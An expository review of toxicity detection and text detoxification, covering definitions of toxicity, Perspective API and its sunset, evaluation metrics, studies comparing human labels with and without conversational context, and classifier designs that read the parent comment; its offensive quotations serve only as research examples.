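# Toxicity detection and text detoxification with language models: context, rewriting methods and evaluation

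## What counts as toxic, and what detection and rewriting do

Toxicity detection means deciding whether a text, usually an online comment, is rude or abusive. Text detoxification means rewriting such a text in civil words while keeping its meaning. Websites use detection to sort the comments their moderators have to read, and social scientists use it to measure how people treat each other online. A rewriting tool could offer commenters a politer version before they post.

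Detection and rewriting can both go wrong when a system sees a comment without its context. In an example from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), "Keep the hell out" is a harmless reply to the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" A moderator who reads only the reply will probably call it toxic. The comment being judged is the target comment, and the comment it replies to is the parent comment. Without the parent, a detection system will tend to flag the target, and a rewriting system might turn it into "Please stay away", which is polite and grammatical but no longer answers the question.

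### Toxicity and its neighbours

Most researchers in this area work from a definition by Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw's page explaining its Perspective API classifier, describes toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of a discussion. This definition mentions neither swearing nor the victim's identity. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, accordingly use "toxic" as an umbrella term for what other researchers call offensive, abusive or hateful.

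Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, while toxicity covers rude language in general (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). "You are an idiot" is toxic but is not hate speech. Profanity is defined by vocabulary. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey by Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), includes a comment that dismisses a film with two swear words, which counts as obscene but has no human target.

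Research on political debate usually uses the term "incivility". Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, note that a norm of civility can protect marginalised people by extending respect to everyone, but can also serve to silence people who are rightly angry. They also object that "toxicity" lumps justified outrage together with trolling and intent to harm.

Researchers define even a single category, such as hate speech, differently. Kiritchenko and colleagues point to messages that count as hate speech in one well-known dataset but not under the definitions behind two others. They also cite a re-examination of two widely used datasets, one of them Jigsaw's, in which researchers questioned 10–15% of the labels. A classifier trained on one dataset therefore learns toxicity as that dataset labels it.

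Toxicity in any of these categories can be explicit, expressed in offensive words, or implicit, conveyed through sarcasm, stereotype or ambiguity. One comment in the survey says that white people have fought each other for millennia, then mocks the idea that importing millions of migrants will cause no trouble. It contains no slur but is labelled racist in the dataset. Sometimes the implication is clear only from the conversation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of the reply "Great argument!", which looks like praise until one reads the parent comment, which calls someone "inherently stupid".

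Implicit toxicity is scarce in training data, partly because researchers often collect abusive comments by searching for abusive words. It is also hard to rewrite. Deleting a swear word can fix an explicit insult, but when the claim itself is offensive, a rewrite can't remove the offence without changing the meaning.

### From raters' votes to a flag

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores or labels a text by how toxic it is. Building one starts with people rating example texts. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw, for its main model, paid crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers first took a test on examples with known answers. At least ten of them then rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it.

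The developer then has to turn the raters' votes into a training label. Suppose three raters in ten call a comment toxic. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters do, so this one would be non-toxic. Xenos and colleagues use the share of votes as the label, which gives it 0.3. One hate-speech dataset required only a single vote, so the comment would be positive under its rule. Keeping the share preserves the difference between a comment that split the raters and one that all of them called toxic. Xenos and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on shares outperformed those trained on majority labels.

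During training, the model converts each comment into numbers and predicts the raters' answer. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to bring the prediction closer to that answer, and repeats this over many thousands of comments. In its early work, Jigsaw counted words and ignored their order. Its production system gave each word a list of numbers learned from large collections of text, so that words with related meanings had similar numbers, and passed these lists to a neural network. Since 2018, researchers have mostly started from a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

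The finished classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw's documentation describes as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that half of them miss. To get a yes-or-no answer, the user picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones.

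### Counting a classifier's errors

Take an invented forum with 1,000 comments, of which raters call 80 toxic. The proportion is realistic, since raters called 7.6% of the 1.25 million news comments in Yue's study toxic. A classifier at some threshold sorts them like this:

| | Toxic according to raters | Non-toxic according to raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the comment | 60 | 92 | 152 |
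| Classifier lets it pass | 20 | 828 | 848 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches: 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it wrongly flags: 92 of 920, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 60 of 152, or 39%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

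F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.52

Accuracy is a poor measure of the classifier's performance here. The classifier matches the raters' labels on 888 of 1,000 comments, but a program that flagged nothing would match them on 920.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of comments that are toxic. If the same classifier is run on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments, with recall still at 75% and the false-positive rate still at 10%, it makes 375 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. Precision rises from 39% to 88% and F1 from 0.52 to 0.81, although the classifier has not changed. Researchers often build test sets with a much higher share of toxic comments than a real forum contains, so precision and F1 measured on such a set do not apply to the forum.

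Papers in this area also often report ROC AUC and Cohen's kappa. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn toxic comment above a randomly drawn non-toxic one, so it needs no threshold. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond the level expected by chance, given how often each set uses the label "toxic". It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, and in the table above it is 0.46.

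### What a rewrite has to do

A detoxified rewrite has to be civil, keep the meaning of the original, and read fluently. Each requirement is easy to meet if one neglects the others. For example, cutting the last word from "this movie was a piece of shit" removes the obscenity but leaves a broken sentence. "I enjoyed this movie" is civil and fluent but misstates the writer's opinion. Returning the original unchanged preserves the meaning but also the obscenity. "This movie was very bad" does reasonably well on all three requirements, although a reader might feel that it loses some of the disgust, and people can disagree about whether disgust is part of the meaning.

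Some comments, such as one that only tells its recipient to burn in hell, have no content apart from the hostility. A system rewriting such a comment must either return something hostile or invent a message the writer never sent.

Developers also speak of detoxifying a language model, which means changing it so that its own output is less toxic, for example by removing toxic text from its training data. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data in this way, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Text detoxification is different because it rewrites a particular sentence that a person wrote and has to preserve its meaning.

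### Perspective API

For almost a decade, this field relied on one classifier, Perspective API, for much of its measurement of toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, after its staff had met women whom Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games, had tried to silence. Through the API, a website could send a text over the internet and get back a toxicity score, along with separate scores for attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. The website could then warn commenters before they posted, put the worst comments at the top of a moderator's list, or let readers hide them. The service was free, and Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. Conversation AI, the research effort behind the models, advised early on against using them to moderate automatically, because they made too many errors.

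Perspective scored each text without its conversation. Rieder and Skop found that its "context" setting did nothing at the time of their study. So "Keep the hell out" would get the same score whether it answered a question about a film or a newcomer's request to join a group.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and sorted them by purpose:

| What the researchers did with Perspective | Papers |
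|---|---|
| Tested it as a classifier | 83 |
| Graded the output of large language models or tested them for safety | 61 |
| Measured online discourse | 50 |
| Filtered training text for language models | 29 |
| Criticised it | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective for grading, measuring or filtering, so its errors carried over into their results. The 83 tests of Perspective are less reassuring than their number suggests, because the test sets labelled for toxicity usually used the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement with those labels shows that the model learned the scheme, but does not show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

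Hartmann and colleagues' main complaint is about that scheme. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave. The instructions to raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, asked for a comment of that kind "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave", so either condition is enough. A crude joke that puts nobody off and a courteous remark that makes a newcomer feel unwelcome are both toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. The mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data, because the question given to raters of Civil Comments, the archive of news comments that Yue uses, requires both conditions. But a researcher who relied on the published definition could not know which rule had shaped a given score.

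Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the second condition itself. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time those people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations grew larger and deeper than others. This evidence against the definition is weaker than it may seem, because a thread can grow even as the person under attack leaves it. But it is a reason not to treat "makes people leave" as a fixed property of a text, since the same comment can repel one reader and hold another.

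The vague definition made the toxicity score easy to use for other purposes, and some researchers used it to study hate speech or political incivility. When Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets, the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

Averaging Perspective's scores over a forum, or counting those above 0.5, is not a sound way to estimate the share of toxic comments. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real forum resembles. Suppose that nine in ten comments with a score of 0.9 in such a collection were toxic. In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as in the collection, there would be about 72 toxic comments with that score for every 92 harmless ones, so only 44% would be toxic. The scores also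 did not match individual readers' judgements. In the study *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective's ratings of content scored as 90% likely to be toxic.

Perspective's other faults included unannounced retraining and errors on identity terms and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues concede that such faults are easy to list because Jigsaw published so much about the system, and that the amount of criticism does not mean Perspective is worse than commercial tools nobody can inspect.

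Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and it offers users no direct help in moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later classifiers can be compared with it. Perspective's definition of toxicity will remain in use through Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on the datasets Jigsaw released for its public competitions.

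## Labelling comments with and without the conversation

Most toxicity classifiers learn from labels by people who saw each comment on its own. One much-used source of such labels is Civil Comments, the archive of a commenting platform that served about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. The platform's owners released the comments when it shut down, according to Hugging Face, and Jigsaw added toxicity labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 1.8 million comments, which crowd workers rated on Jigsaw's four-point scale. About 8% were labelled toxic. The archive often includes the parent comment, but the raters could not see it, according to the dataset's TensorFlow page.

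Out-of-context labels come from people who read only the comment, while in-context labels come from people who also read some of the earlier conversation. Several research groups have collected both kinds for the same comments to measure how much the conversation matters. They agree that it changes some labels, but disagree on how many and on whether it makes comments seem more or less toxic.

### More toxic on Wikipedia, less abusive on Twitter

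Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and gave them to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the researchers averaged and rounded their answers to get one label per comment from each group.

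The workers without context called 11 comments toxic, and those with context called 16 toxic. Nine comments became toxic in context and four stopped being toxic, so 13 labels (5.2%) changed. The slogan "Pigs Are People Too" looks harmless alone but became toxic in context, where it answers a question about a lesbian user. A comment that included the words "Burn a gay?" stopped being toxic in context. It replied to a comment about a flame drawn on top of a gay pride emblem, and the writer was asking how people might misread the picture.

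Pavlopoulos and colleagues report the rise from 11 to 16 as statistically significant, but the 13 changed labels are weak evidence that context increases toxic labels. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. Their second dataset, of 20,000 talk-page comments, is stronger evidence. Workers labelled 59 of 10,000 comments toxic without context (0.6%) and 151 of the other 10,000 toxic with it (1.5%), a difference far too large to be chance. But because the two halves contain different comments, nobody can count how many labels context changed.

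Some of the extra toxic labels may come from the labelling task rather than the content of the conversation. In pilot runs, workers who saw more of the thread tended to ignore it, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked the in-context group whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. This question gave workers a reason to read the parent, but it also made them think about toxicity twice, which may have made them quicker to see it.

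Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, got the opposite result on Twitter. They started from a set of about 100,000 tweets and kept the 8,018 that were still online and had at least one tweet before them in the conversation. Three crowd workers read the preceding tweets and then judged whether each tweet was abusive. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets alone. Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the conversation, but only 800 (10%) with it.

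Much of the difference comes from swearing among friends. In one exchange, a user jokes about phoning someone to ask, with plenty of swearing, why an email has gone unanswered. Another user replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now". Read alone, the reply looks like the end of a quarrel, but in context it continues the joke. Menini and colleagues checked every tweet against a list of profanities and computed phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Between containing a profanity and being labelled "abusive", phi was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Part of the drop occurs because two properties can't correlate perfectly when one is much rarer than the other. But even with only 800 abusive tweets, phi could have reached at least 0.54, so the workers who saw the conversation did rely less on swear words.

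Menini and colleagues also report that tweets with longer context were labelled abusive less often. Workers who saw the context labelled 12% of tweets abusive when one tweet preceded them, 10% when two to five did, and 6% when more did. Part of this decline is unrelated to what the workers read, since workers who saw no context labelled 20%, 18% and 14% of the same three groups abusive. But the relative drop between workers without context and those with it grows with the length of the context, from 42% to 47% to 56%, so reading a longer conversation probably does lead workers to label fewer tweets abusive.

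The fall from 18% to 10% may not apply to Twitter in general for another reason. When the researchers went back for the conversations, they could retrieve 55% of the tweets labelled non-abusive in the original dataset, but only 38% of those labelled abusive. Users had deleted some, and Twitter had suspended some of the accounts. The missing tweets probably include much of the most obvious abuse, which would leave the sample with an unusually high share of friendly swearing.

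### How far a single comment moves

A majority label hides small shifts, so Xenos and colleagues compared shares of raters instead. They took 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, which already had out-of-context labels, and paid five new raters per comment to judge the target with its parent in view. The resulting dataset is called Civil Comments in Context, or CCC. For each comment they computed its context sensitivity:

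context sensitivity = share of raters calling it toxic without the parent − share calling it toxic with the parent

A positive value means that the comment looked more toxic on its own than in context, and a negative value means the reverse. The paper illustrates both directions with a pair of comments, which also appear in its shorter version, *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021).

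One comment is "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale." Without the parent comment, it could be teasing or a line from a story about children, and 36.6% of raters called it toxic. The parent is "Oh Don..... you are soooo predictable", so the comment is a retort in a squabble between two commenters. When raters saw the parent, 80% called the comment toxic. The context sensitivity is 36.6 − 80 = −43.4 percentage points.

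In the other target comment, the writer asks, "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and then accuses someone of bigotry and racism. On its own the comment reads as an outburst, and 70% of raters called it toxic. Its parent comment is a claim that an unnamed "they" destroyed the environment in their own country and are now coming to do the same here. The target comment is an objection to that generalisation, and none of the five raters who saw both comments called it toxic. The context sensitivity is 70 − 0 = +70 points.

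Across CCC, adding context left the toxicity score unchanged for 66.1% of comments, lowered it for 24.3% and raised it for 9.6%. When Xenos and colleagues converted the scores into yes-or-no labels, only 5.3% of the labels changed with context, almost exactly the same proportion as in the small Wikipedia experiment.

The choice of raters can change a comment's score even when context doesn't matter, so these figures don't show that context matters for a third of comments. Suppose about one reader in ten would call a mildly rude comment toxic, whether or not they see the parent. Ten people rate it without the parent, and one calls it toxic. Five other people rate it with the parent, and none does. The context sensitivity is 10 − 0 = 10 points, entirely because of which people happened to rate the comment.

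This kind of noise can also make scores fall more often than they rise. If the parent never mattered and every rater had a 3% chance of calling any comment toxic, then with ten raters out of context and five in context, the score would fall for 22.6% of comments, rise for 13.7% and stay the same for 63.7%. That is not far from the published pattern. Falls outnumber rises because ten raters are more likely than five to produce at least one stray toxic vote. The average context sensitivity would still be zero, so the average is a better guide to direction than a count of rises and falls.

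Xenos and colleagues state that ten people rated each original comment, but the number varied. Jigsaw showed comments to between three and ten raters, and some to as many as thousands, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The "tattle tale" comment's share of 36.6% requires at least 30 raters, while Yue finds that 66% of the comments in the corpus have only four. With four raters out of context and five in context, the same calculation, which assumes that parent comments have no effect, gives a fall in toxicity score for 11% of comments and a rise for 13%. The surplus of falls over rises in CCC is larger than in either calculation, so it probably isn't all sampling noise. It could still come from the raters, since the in-context group worked on a different project, probably on a different platform, and may have been more lenient.

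Uneven panel sizes also affect Xenos and colleagues' observation that fewer comments scored above 0.2 in context than out of context. A single toxic vote puts a comment above that threshold in a panel of four, where it gives a score of 0.25, but not in a panel of five, where it gives exactly 0.2.

In one experiment, Xenos and colleagues set a threshold for each comment to separate real context sensitivity from noise. The threshold was the sum of the standard errors of the in-context and out-of-context shares, and they counted a comment as context-sensitive if its value exceeded that sum. The usual standard error for a share s from n raters is √(s(1 − s)/n). If ten people rated the question about Chinese people without the conversation, its threshold is about 14.5 points, well below its value of 70. The "tattle tale" comment moved by 43.4 points, and its threshold is at most 27. But the rule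 as the paper states it would exclude this comment, because its value is negative and only positive values can exceed the threshold.

The threshold is also too low. In the example of one vote in ten against none in five, the standard errors are 9.5 points and 0, so a difference of 10 points passes even though the parent changed nobody's mind. The formula gives any unanimous panel a standard error of zero, even though a sixth rater might disagree with the first five. A more reliable test would use the same number of raters in both conditions and check how often two panels that both see the comment alone differ by as much as the two conditions do.

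Counting rises and falls can also miss a change in which comments are labelled toxic. In Yue's analysis of CCC, raters who could see the parent comment gave a larger share of their toxic labels to replies to toxic comments. These replies were 2.48 times as likely as replies to non-toxic comments to be labelled toxic out of context, and 3.36 times as likely in context. Some of this difference may again come from the panels, because Yue also shows that the ratio grows with the number of raters behind each label.

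### Replies that attack hate

The reply about Chinese people is counter speech, a reply that challenges or condemns hateful speech, sometimes harshly. With only the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic", raters can't record that a comment is hostile because it opposes something worse. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had raters choose between hate, counter-hate and neutral.

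They searched Reddit for comments containing words from two lexicons of hate terms. Each comment they found entered the dataset both as a target paired with its parent and as a parent paired with each of its replies, which produced 6,846 pairs. One group of crowd workers labelled the targets with the parent in view, and a separate group labelled them without it. Five people judged each target. The researchers then discarded the work of the least reliable raters, one at a time, until the remaining raters reached a standard level of agreement.

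Raters labelled "Found the short guy!" as neutral when they saw it alone, but as hate when they saw that it was a reply to a man of average height complaining about tall people and their seats. They changed the label of "You're a sick person" from hate to counter-hate when they saw that the parent comment had told someone to go and watch incest porn.

Yu and colleagues' table shows that 34.2% of the comments raters labelled as hate when they saw the parent comment had been labelled neutral without it, as had 55.1% of those labelled counter-hate. Yu and colleagues describe the change backwards, writing that these percentages of hate and counter-hate comments become neutral when raters see the parent. But each row of the table stands for a label given with the parent and adds up to 100%, so the percentages are shares of the comments given that label in context.

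With the parent in view, 28% of all targets were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Multiplying each row of the published table by these shares gives the approximate number of comments, out of every 100, that took each path:

| | Hate without parent | Counter-hate without parent | Neutral without parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with parent | 16 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Counter-hate with parent | 4 | 6 | 13 | 23 |
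| Neutral with parent | 5 | 4 | 40 | 49 |
| Total | 25 | 12 | 63 | 100 |

About 38 in 100 labels changed, which is a lot but does not support the abstract's statement that judgments change for most comments. The share of hate rose only from 25% to 28%, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, while counter-hate almost doubled. Four of the 25 comments that looked hateful in isolation were attacks on hate, and a moderator using the out-of-context labels would have removed them too.

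Some of the 38 changes reflect ordinary disagreement between annotators, since different people labelled the two versions. Yu and colleagues did not have a second group label the same comments under the same conditions, so there is no way to tell how many.

### Why the studies disagree

Ideally, the same people would label the same comments with and without the conversation. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, came closest to this. They sampled 100 discussion threads, containing 10,759 comments, from under YouTube videos about COVID-19. Ten master's students in Slovenia, each of whom had already labelled about 20,000 English comments, first labelled the comments in whole threads, shown under their videos. Two weeks later they labelled the comments singly and in random order. Two students judged each comment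 in each round, but no student judged the same comment twice.

The students chose between four classes: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. They used "acceptable" 2.5 percentage points more often when they couldn't see the thread, so context made comments look slightly worse. The difference was largest between the two extreme classes. In 62 pairs of judgments, a comment was violent in context and acceptable alone, against 23 pairs the other way round. For example, both students labelled "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" acceptable on its own, but violent when they saw that it was posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress.

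| Study | Comments | What in-context raters saw | Raters in the two conditions | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 and 20,000 from Wikipedia | Parent and discussion title | Separate groups for the 250 | Toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%, and from 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 from news sites | Parent | Different projects | Toxicity score fell for 24.3%, rose for 9.6% |
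| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 from Twitter | All preceding tweets | Same pool | Abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 from Reddit | Parent | Separate groups | Hate rose from about 25% to 28%, counter-hate from about 12% to 23% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 from YouTube | Video and whole thread | Same ten people | Unacceptable share rose by 2.5 points |

Two of these papers misreport earlier results. Xenos and colleagues call the fall they found consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, but both of that study's datasets showed a rise. Ljubešić and colleagues cite CCC as a second case of context producing more toxic labels, when it produced fewer. Menini and colleagues correctly note that their result contradicts the Wikipedia one.

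A large part of the disagreement over whether context raises or lowers the number of toxic labels may come from how many toxic comments each sample contained to begin with. Of the 250 Wikipedia comments, 11 were toxic without context, and four of these (36%) lost the label in context. Of the other 239, nine (4%) gained it. Toxic labels were much more likely to change, but nearly all the comments started as non-toxic, so more comments gained the label than lost it. At the same two rates, a sample like the Twitter one, where 18% of comments look abusive in isolation, would have about 7 comments in 100 lose the label and 3 gain it, so the total would fall. Four comments out of 11 are too few to give a reliable rate, so this calculation can't be used to predict what will happen on another platform. But it does show that the same effect of context on individual comments can raise the total in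 one sample and lower it in another.

How researchers choose comments determines how many look toxic on their own and how much the parent comment adds. Wikipedia editors mostly discuss articles, so a random talk-page comment is rarely hostile, with or without its parent. Yu and colleagues searched for hate words and also collected the replies, so many of their target comments respond to something offensive. Counter speech occurs in such replies, and readers most need the parent to interpret them. Their 38% figure applies to conversations that contain hate words, and a moderator of an ordinary forum should expect a lower one.

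The number of changes also depends on the choice of labels. Merging Yu and colleagues' "counter-hate" and "neutral" labels into a single "not hate" label reduces the 38 changes per 100 comments to about 21, because a move from neutral to counter-hate no longer counts. The unit matters even more with CCC, where a third of the scores changed but only about one label in 20 did.

The studies also differ in what they count as context. A parent comment can reveal a joke or an insult, but it may not reveal what the discussion is about. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) left out the parent comment and showed raters the title and image of the Reddit post instead. Raters judged more of the 1,500 comments toxic with that context than without it. The students in the YouTube study, who saw the video's topic as well as the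 thread, also gave more negative labels with context. In the Twitter study, raters saw only the preceding tweets as context and gave fewer negative labels with it. Perhaps the topic tends to reveal a hidden target while preceding messages tend to reveal a friendly tone, but nobody has tested the two kinds of context on the same comments.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of context on 2,520 machine-written posts about eight identity groups. The large language model GPT-4o wrote a comment before and a comment after each post, once to create a harmful setting and once to create a harmless one. The researchers discarded the poor settings, which left 4,302 posts with context. Raters called 40% of the posts toxic both with and without context, but labels moved in different directions depending on whom the post was about. Context turned benign labels into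 toxic ones for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly did the reverse for the other five groups. Because the researchers asked for both harmful and harmless settings, the equal totals are weak evidence about real conversations. Still, they are a good reason to count changes comment by comment, since comparing totals would have shown no effect. The study also compared raters from inside and outside each group, and the later section on who is speaking and about whom discusses that comparison.

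Of the studies that measure the direction of context's effect on labels, the YouTube study has the best design, and it found a small effect. The same people rated the comments in both rounds, so a change of raters can't explain the result. But the raters were ten students from one country, they labelled the threads before the single comments, and all the videos were about the pandemic. A forum that wants to know how context would change its own labels would need to label a few hundred of its own comments with and without the conversation, because published percentages can't substitute for that.

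### What to show annotators, and how to get them to read it

More information might overload raters and make their labels worse. Ljubešić and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often the students agreed with each other. Agreement was higher for eight of the ten students when they could see the thread, by an average of 3.5 points on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The gain was clearer for replies than for the comments that open a thread. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels were correct, but there was no sign of overload. In the large Wikipedia dataset, agreement was about the same with context (an alpha of 70) as without it (72), though this was measured on only 123 texts.

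Raters should see at least the parent comment, since without it they can't recognise most counter speech. They should also see the title of the article, post or video, which is short and usually indicates the topic. Ljubešić and colleagues examined comments that were labelled violent in one round and acceptable in the other. They traced most of the reversals to the topic of the video and the discussion as a whole, and few to the nearest replies.

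In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) consider showing the full thread ideal but impractical, because raters would have to read up to dozens of comments for each judgment. They instead cut Reddit discussions into chains in which each comment replies to the one before, aiming for five comments per chain. Raters see the text of the original post and one chain, laid out as on Reddit, with the target comment highlighted. Schouten and colleagues take it as settled that raters need the conversation, and they did not collect labels without context for comparison.

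A chain like this can include replies posted after the target comment, and so can the whole threads on YouTube. Later replies may help a rater, since an angry answer suggests that the target gave offence. But software that screens a comment before it appears won't have those replies, so its training labels should come from raters who saw only the target and what came before it.

Xenos and colleagues describe in-context labelling as expensive, while Ljubešić and colleagues call the costs of labelling with and without context comparable. Both can be right, because they organised the work differently. In CCC, raters judged scattered comments. The average target comment has 56.5 words and the average parent 68.8, so showing the parent more than doubles the reading. The students who labelled YouTube comments worked through each thread from beginning to end, so each comment they judged served as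 context for the next. Labelling whole threads in order is the cheaper way to get context, as long as the project needs labels for every comment in them.

Raters may not read the parent comment even when it is shown to them. Yu and colleagues showed the parent first and made raters wait, for a time that depended on its length, before they could click through to the target comment. Raters then had to wait again before answering. A delay can't force raters to pay attention, but it means they save no time by skipping the parent, and unlike the additional question in the Wikipedia study, it doesn't bring up toxicity. In a follow-up with 500 more comments, Xenos and colleagues asked raters whether the parent had helped them. That question is useful for finding context-sensitive comments, but raters can answer it without having read the parent.

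Menini and colleagues used tweets with known answers as one in every five items to catch careless workers. The same method could check whether raters read the context, if the answers to some test items depended on the parent comment. One such item could be "Keep the hell out" as a reply to a question about a film title, because a rater who labels it toxic there has not read the question.

The available labels also matter. A rater who understands that "You're a sick person" is a rebuke to someone else's abuse needs a way to record that. Yu and colleagues provide a counter-hate label. Schouten and colleagues ask separately whether a comment might be toxic and whether it is a reasoned reply offering another view, so a rater can answer yes to both.

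## Giving a classifier the conversation

A classifier that reads only the target comment gives "Keep the hell out" the same score in every conversation. People change some of their labels when they see the parent comment, so a classifier that also reads the parent should match their judgement more closely. Most experiments have found small gains or none, but the early tests are weak evidence about how much context could help, because few comments in them depended on context and the classifiers had few toxic examples to learn from.

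### Ways to supply the context

The simplest way to add context is to paste the parent comment in front of the target comment and score the two as one text. This works with any classifier, even one the user can't retrain, such as Perspective. But nothing in the input marks which comment to score, so a polite reply to an insult may score as high as the insult.

Developers can give a language model such as BERT both comments, with a separator token (a marker that isn't a word) between them. BERT's original training included pairs of texts divided in this way. The model's representation of each word can draw on every word in both comments, so it could learn that "hell out" in the reply repeats words from the question. BERT condenses the pair into one vector (a list of numbers), which a small network turns into a toxicity score. The model learns to use the parent comment only if its training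 data contain enough comments whose label depends on the parent.

A developer can also use two encoders, networks that each turn a text into a vector. One reads the parent and the other reads the target, and a final network computes the score from both vectors side by side. This keeps the comments apart, but the final network receives only a summary of each one, which may omit details such as the phrase "hell out" in the question about the film.

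Longer conversations branch when several people reply to the same comment, and some models represent these branches as a graph. GraphNLI, a baseline in *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos et al., 2026), starts from the target post and takes random steps through the thread, mostly towards the opening post. It encodes each post it reaches separately, then predicts the target's toxicity from all of them.

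DeTox-Fed classifies whole conversations on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. It builds a graph for each server, with conversations as nodes and links between those that share participants. Each node starts with 401 numbers, which describe the shape of the reply tree, the participants' activity, the sentiment of the posts and the pace of the replies. A graph neural network then updates each conversation's numbers using those of its neighbours. It could learn, for example, that a thread is more likely to be toxic if the same people have quarrelled elsewhere.

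The labels for DeTox-Fed came from other models. In one version, the classifier Detoxify scored each post on its own, and a rule marked a conversation as toxic if its opening post or enough of its replies passed a threshold. In another, the LLM GPT-5.6 Sol labelled whole conversations. Leonidou and colleagues report that DeTox-Fed performs competitively with GraphNLI and leading LLMs, but a good score on such labels shows only that it can reproduce another model's output, not that it judges context as people do.

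An LLM needs no special design to use the conversation, since its prompt can include the parent comment, the whole thread or a plain-language description of the situation.

### Why the first tests found no reliable gain

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried three ways of giving a classifier the parent comment on their Wikipedia data: joining it to the target comment, putting a separator between the two, and using a separate encoder for each. They trained some classifiers on the 10,000 comments labelled without context and others on the 10,000 labelled with it, and tested all of them against in-context labels. They also tested Perspective and a version of BERT trained on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments. Both had been trained without context and received the parent at test time, pasted onto the target.

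The table gives ROC AUC on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over five random splits of the data. The BERT model in the first two rows was trained on the out-of-context Wikipedia labels.

| Classifier | Design | Target only | With parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | Separator token | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | Separate encoders | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | Joined text | 78.1 | 81.7 |
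| Perspective | Joined text | 79.3 | 81.9 |

Neither gain was statistically significant. Training on in-context labels didn't help either, as BERT then scored 73.5 both on the target alone and on the target joined to its context with a separator.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this to how rarely context matters. In their set of 250 comments, seeing the parent comment changed 5.2% of the labels. A classifier that ignored the parent but otherwise matched the raters perfectly would therefore be 94.8% accurate. Context could add at most about 5 points to that, and a real classifier would gain less.

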